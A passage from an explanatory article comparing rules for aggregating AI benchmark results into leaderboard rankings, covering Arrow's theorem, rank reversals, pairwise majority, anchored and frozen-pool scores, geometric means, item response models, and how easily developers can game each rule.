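- *Non-dictatorship*: no single task always decides the overall order of every pair of models.
- *Pareto efficiency*: a model that beats another on every task ranks above it overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA)*: if two lists of models both contain A and B, and A and B are in the same order on every task in both lists, then their overall order is also the same in both.
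- *Universality*: there are at least three tasks, and the rule works for every list of at least three models and every possible combination of task orders.

This version of IIA, unlike Arrow's, compares any two lists of models, so it directly rules out rank reversals. Mean win rate meets the other three conditions, so it must violate this one.

The proof is short for rules that treat all tasks alike and all models alike. Suppose three tasks rank three models as follows:

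- Task 1: P, Q, R
- Task 2: Q, R, P
- Task 3: R, P, Q

P beats Q on two tasks out of three, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. Under IIA and equal treatment, a 2–1 result must always have the same effect, so there are only three possibilities:

- The winner ranks higher. P is then above Q, Q above R and R above P, which is not a ranking.
- The loser ranks higher. This produces the same circle in the opposite direction.
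- The two models tie. Now change the orders to R, P, Q on one task and P, Q, R on the other two. P and Q both have a 2–1 result against R, so both tie with R and therefore with each other. But P beats Q on every task, so Pareto efficiency requires P to rank higher.

Arrow's full theorem also covers rules that treat tasks unequally. They fail too, unless one task is a dictator.

### Do real benchmarks escape the theorem?

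*Beyond Arrow* accepts the theorem but argues that universality is an unreasonable demand. The measures in a benchmark are related in systematic ways, so many combinations of orders may never occur, and a rule only has to work for the ones that do. The paper shows that pairwise majority, which ranks A above B if A wins more of their comparisons, meets all the other conditions when the orders have a suitable structure.

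One such structure is *single-peakedness*, which requires that the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure is highest for one model and falls as you move away from that model in either direction. For example, the paper compares three OpenAI models on MMLU's questions about human aging. GPT-4 Preview was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. With GPT-4 in the middle of the line, accuracy falls from GPT-4 Preview to GPT-3.5, speed falls in the opposite direction, and brevity peaks in the middle. GPT-4 beats each of the other models on two of the three measures.

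Single-peaked orders rule out circles because, of any three models, no measure ranks the one in the middle of the line last. Call the three L, M and R, with M in the middle. If most measures put L above M, those measures must rank the three L, M, R, so most also put L above R. This rules out a circle in which L beats M, M beats R and R beats L. The same argument with L and R swapped rules out the opposite circle.

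The researchers tested for this structure in HELM's MMLU results, using 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 combinations of three to six measures. Of the 3,486 settings, 1,426 (41%) had single-peaked orders in all 57 subjects. That figure partly reflects the choice of measures, since four of the six were slightly different ways of checking whether an answer was correct. Of the 415 settings that used only these four, 411 had single-peaked orders in every subject, compared with 1,015 of the 3,071 that included speed or answer length.

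Single-peaked orders also become rarer as the number of models grows. With three measures, the share of individual subjects with single-peaked orders fell from 93% for three models to 23% for nine. That is far above the 0.004% expected if nine models were ordered at random, so real benchmarks clearly have structure. But a leaderboard with dozens or hundreds of models is unlikely to pass the test. Removing a model from a single-peaked table leaves it single-peaked, but adding one may not, so maintainers would have to repeat the test after every addition.

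The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhang and Hardt use their measure of diversity as a stand-in for universality and find that benchmarks with similar tasks are more stable. *Beyond Arrow* finds that all its favourable structures are more common when the measures agree. The theorem therefore matters most for benchmarks that combine very different abilities or goals.

### Pairwise majority

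In the five-task example, A beats B on three tasks, so pairwise majority ranks A above B whether or not C is on the list. C loses to A by 3–2 and to B by 5–0, so the full order is A, B, C.

Changing one of C's scores would turn this ranking into a cycle. If C had scored 95 instead of 40 on the first task, it would beat A on tasks 1, 4 and 5, while B would still beat C on four tasks and A would still beat B on three. Zhang and Hardt's nine-task example is also cyclic before the fourth model is added, because P beats Q 6–3, Q beats R 7–2, and R beats P 5–4.

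*Beyond Arrow* found a real cycle in MMLU's formal logic questions:

- GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length.
- Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed.
- GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and answer length.

The researchers found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they tried every combination of three measures out of six and counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle under any combination. In their 3,486 systematic settings, pairwise majority produced a consistent ranking for 94% of the individual subjects, compared with 67% for random orders. With nine models and three measures, the figure was 80%. The voters in all these tests were measures such as accuracy and speed, so the results don't directly show how often cycles occur when the voters are tasks.

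When there is a cycle, the paper recommends looking for a model that beats every other one. If none exists, the leaderboard can publish a shortlist, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside the group. On OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets with results for seven classifiers, pairwise majority gave a full ranking on 40 datasets and a clear winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, it gave a shortlist with fewer than seven classifiers.

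A leaderboard that needs a complete order still has to break the cycle, and this step can bring reversals back. In the changed example, all three models are on the shortlist. Ranking them by mean raw score would keep A first, but a Borda count among the three would put B ahead of A by 6 points to 5.

Combining subjects raises a similar problem. *Beyond Arrow* applies majority rule within each of the 57 subjects, then selects the most representative of the resulting rankings, much as a median represents a list of numbers. The proof of independence covers only the first step. The second step compares entire rankings, so adding models can change which ranking it selects and therefore the order of two earlier models.

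Pairwise majority also ignores the size of each win. A would still rank above B if its lead on tasks 1 to 3 were one point instead of 30.

### Raw means

The other remedies avoid Arrow's theorem by using more information than the order of the listed models on each task. The simplest is to average raw scores, as HELM's newer leaderboards do. A's mean is 74 and B's is 68 whatever C scores.

The drawback of using the mean is that tasks with widely spread scores have more influence. Zhang and Hardt demonstrated this by imagining that a benchmark's organisers replace some of the correct answers in a task's key with random ones. This moves all models' scores towards the level of guessing and shrinks the gaps between them, but leaves their expected order on the task unchanged. If random answers replaced half of the key on tasks 1 to 3 in the five-task example, A's lead on each would shrink from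 30 points to 15. B would go from 6 points behind A in the mean to 3 points ahead, while their win rates would not change.

On seven benchmarks that rank by mean score, the researchers searched for the amounts of noise that would disturb the ranking most. For the top 100 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the worst case reversed 54% of all pairs. When at least half of each task's answer key had to stay intact, the worst case reversed 13% of pairs and moved one model by about 45 places. On SuperGLUE, whose tasks are more alike, the worst case without that limit reversed only 12% of pairs.

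These are worst cases, and organisers don't add noise on purpose. But tasks also differ in spread for ordinary reasons, such as difficulty or the number of faulty questions, and these differences affect the ranking in the same way.

### Fixed anchors

A leaderboard can control the weight of each task by choosing two anchors, a lower and an upper reference score:

anchored score = (raw score − lower anchor)/(upper anchor − lower anchor).

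This is the min-max formula with anchors that stay fixed when a model joins. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that the company used to compare its own models during development. The lower anchor was the score of a model the company wanted to match or exceed, and the upper anchor was the score of a stronger model, its current target. Scores below 0 or above 1 kept their values, so a model got credit for exceeding the upper anchor.

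If the anchors are 0 and 100 on all five tasks, A leads B by 0.74 to 0.68, just as with raw means. If they are 40 and 90 on the last two tasks, A scores 0.2 on each of those and B scores 0.8, which puts B ahead by 0.68 to 0.62. B leads whenever the anchors on tasks 1 to 3 are more than 1.5 times as far apart as those on tasks 4 and 5. C doesn't affect the order of A and B in either case, but whoever chooses the anchors can.

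If two reference models serve as anchors and score nearly the same on a benchmark, the divisor is tiny and that benchmark dominates the average. If the supposedly stronger model does worse, the divisor is negative and better results lower the score. Random-guess accuracy and a perfect score are safer anchors for multiple-choice tests, and they never go out of date. But some measures, such as forecasting error, have no natural worst value.

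Anchors based on models go out of date. Reflection AI replaced its upper anchors with stronger models as development progressed, and warned that aggregate scores are directly comparable only if they use the same references. Each update can change the order. Suppose a leaderboard first sets its anchors to the lowest and highest scores of A and B, which gives A 0.60 and B 0.40. If it then updates the anchors to include C, B moves ahead of A, 0.64 to 0.60, the same reversal as under ordinary min-max scores. Fixed anchors have the advantage that this can happen only on a date the maintainers choose.

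Anchors can also come from a sample. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) compares min-max scaling over a whole batch of essays with scaling estimated from 30 held-out essays per prompt and applied unchanged to the rest. Because the result depends on which 30 essays are sampled, the researchers averaged it over 200 random samples.

### Percentiles against a frozen pool

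A leaderboard can still use percentiles if it computes them against a fixed pool. Suppose it freezes a pool of A and B before C arrives, and scores each model by the share of this pool that it beats, counting a tie as half and each of A and B as tied with itself. Over the five tasks, A averages 0.55, B averages 0.45, and C averages 0.2. Win rates against the live pool, which includes C, would have put B ahead of A.

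This rule uses only the order of models on each task, but Arrow's theorem does not exclude it because the rule only partly satisfies IIA. The order of A and B can depend on the frozen models, but not on models added later.

The choice of pool matters as much as the choice of anchors. If the maintainers freeze the pool after C arrives, B leads by 0.63 to 0.57 and keeps that lead. Freezing prevents further reversals, but it also preserves any advantage B gained from C. A pool that contains few closely related models would reduce this problem.

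Freezing the pool also makes some new models impossible to tell apart, and this problem grows with time. A new model that scores 95 on every task and another that scores 99 both beat the entire pool, so they tie at 100%. New models also tie on a task if their scores fall in the same gap between two frozen models. In the pool of A and B, for example, scores of 61 and 89 on the first task earn the same percentile. A larger pool has narrower gaps, but as models improve, more of them will beat every model in it.

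The remedy is to replace the pool from time to time and number each version. For a while after each change, maintainers could publish scores against both the old and new pools, so that readers can tell whether a score changed because of the pool or because of the models.

### Geometric means of ratios

Another option is to divide each model's score by a reference model's score on the same task and take the geometric mean of the ratios, as in fev-bench's skill score.

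The choice of reference model does not affect the order. Let *a*ₜ, *b*ₜ and *r*ₜ be the scores of A, B and the reference on task *t*. Dividing A's geometric mean by B's gives

(∏ *a*ₜ/*r*ₜ)^(1/*n*) / (∏ *b*ₜ/*r*ₜ)^(1/*n*) = (∏ *a*ₜ/*b*ₜ)^(1/*n*).

The reference model cancels out when two other models' scores are divided, so the choice of reference doesn't change their ratio. In the five-task example, A scores 1.46 and B scores 1.39 with C as the reference. With B as the reference, A scores 1.06 and B scores 1. A is 5.7% ahead of B in both cases.

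With an ordinary average of the ratios, the model that ranks first can depend on which model is the reference. With B as the reference, A averages (1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.625 + 0.625)/5 = 1.15 and is ahead. With A as the reference, B averages 1.04 and is ahead.

The reference's results cancel out only if every model has a result on every task. Otherwise, the ratios for two models involve different tasks, and the reference's results on those tasks affect the comparison.

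Unlike average ranks, geometric means take the size of each win into account. Cariou-Kotlarek and Lampos (2026), in *From Jumps to Signatures*, compared six models that generate sequences of events, such as earthquakes or taxi trips. On the six real-world datasets, a competing model had a better average rank than theirs (2.38 to 2.54), but theirs was about 7% better by geometric mean. The two orders differ because a model can win slightly fewer comparisons but by larger margins.

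The drawback of this rule is that it treats equal percentage changes as equally valuable. Doubling a score from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 40 to 80, so tasks where all scores are close to zero can dominate the result. A single score of zero makes the whole product zero. The order can also depend on whether the leaderboard uses accuracy or error. Suppose one model has accuracies of 98% and 60% on two tasks, and another has 94% and 66%. The second has the higher geometric mean accuracy (94 × 66 > 98 × 60), but the first has the lower geometric mean error (2 × 40 < 6 × 34).

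### Item-response models with frozen parameters

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) gives its simplest version, the Rasch model, as a special case:

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

The two-parameter version multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) first estimates difficulties and discriminations from existing results. It then holds them fixed, as HELM does with its stored difficulties, when it estimates a new model's ability, so adding that model does not change the other models' estimates.

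If all models answer the same questions, the Rasch model ranks them by number of correct answers. This is because, at the best fit, a model's expected number of correct answers equals its actual number, and the expected number rises with ability. If the five tasks have the same number of questions, A therefore ranks above B however difficult each task is.

In the two-parameter version, each correct answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination. B would lead if the questions in tasks 4 and 5 had more than 1.5 times the discrimination of the others. Freezing the parameters fixes these weights. If the maintainers re-estimate the parameters after each release, a new model can change the weights and so reverse the order of two other models.

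Anyone who refits the whole statistical model can check for rank reversals. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares fits with 17 and 18 language models by ranking only the 17 that appear in both. This separates changes in the order of those 17 from the shift in places that any new entry causes.

The main advantage of item-response models is that they can compare AI models that answered different questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that ability estimates stay on a common scale in that case, while raw pass rates do not. So a benchmark can give each AI model a short test suited to its level.

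Estimating ability requires stronger assumptions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an ability estimate does not necessarily have the same meaning in every population. For instance, the questions must measure the ability that the statistical model assumes, and must work the same way for different groups of language models. A and B violate the assumption of a single ability, since each is 30 points better than the other on some tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* also uses a version with several abilities per test-taker, which can fit such results better, but a leaderboard would again need a rule for combining those abilities into a ranking.

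The frozen parameters can also be inaccurate. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that human tests typically have thousands of test-takers, while AI benchmarks have many more questions and far fewer models. To check its estimates, the paper splits the models in half and fits the parameters separately to each half. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) used difficulties estimated from reference models to predict a new model's benchmark score from a few answers. This worked well on legal, medical and mathematical questions. On the translation benchmark WMT-14, it did much worse than the other methods, probably in part because translations are rarely simply right or wrong.

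### Which rules are easiest to game?

A developer can also raise a model's place by training it on the benchmark's own tasks. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks this would take under four scoring rules. They assumed that training on a task gives the model a perfect score there and changes nothing else. For each model, they then found the smallest number of tasks that would put it in first place. The table gives the median over all models:

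| Rule | MMLU: 22 models, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard: 4,507 models, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean raw score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median raw score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate was the hardest to game on both benchmarks, because a perfect score earns no more credit than a narrow win. Suppose the leader averages 80% accuracy and a rival averages 70%. The rival gains 30 points on each task it trains to 100%, so it can close the 10-point gap by training on a third of the tasks. If the leader's win rate is 0.9 and the rival's is 0.5, finishing first on a task adds only 0.5 to the rival's win rate there, so it has to train on about 80% of the tasks to catch up.

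The advantage is smaller for models that need to train on only a few tasks to rank first. Training on five subjects would put 14% of the models first on MMLU under the mean score and 5% under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 1.0% and 0.5%.

Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest set of tasks is NP-hard under mean win rate, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, since they found exact solutions for both benchmarks with standard software.

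The study's assumptions favour the developer, because leaked test data may raise a score only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks. The study also covers only one kind of gaming. Under mean win rate, a developer can improve a model's place by submitting slightly weaker versions of it, which has no effect under the other three rules. Switching from mean win rate to the mean score therefore prevents this tactic but makes it easier to gain places with leaked test data.

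Computing percentiles against a frozen pool of models could offer some protection against both. Adding a model would not change the others' scores, and a perfect score on a task would earn no more than any other score that beats the whole pool. Gordienko and colleagues did not test this rule, and the protection would probably weaken as the pool ages. Once the leading models beat nearly the whole pool on most tasks, the gaps between them would be small, and training on a few tasks could be enough to close them.

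### The rules compared

The first column of results shows which of A and B ranks higher in the five-task example after C joins.

| Rule | Higher of A and B | Consistency | Strict independence | IIA | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | B | Yes | No | No | New models can reverse the order of others |
| Mean raw score | A | Yes | Yes | No | Tasks with widely spread scores dominate, and training on a few tasks pays off |
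| Fixed anchors | Depends on the anchors | Yes | Yes, until an update | No | Someone has to choose the anchors and replace outdated ones |
| Percentiles in a frozen pool | A, or B if the pool includes C | Yes | Yes, until a new version | No | Models that beat the whole pool tie |
| Geometric mean of ratios | A | Yes, if no score is zero | Yes | No | Scores near zero can dominate, and accuracy and error can give different orders |
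| Item-response model with frozen parameters | Depends on the discriminations | Yes, if both models answer the same questions and get the same ones right on the new task | Yes, until re-estimation | No | The model has to fit, and there may be too few AI models to estimate it well |
| Pairwise majority | A | Yes | Yes, for each pair | Yes | Cycles can prevent a ranking, and the size of a win doesn't count |
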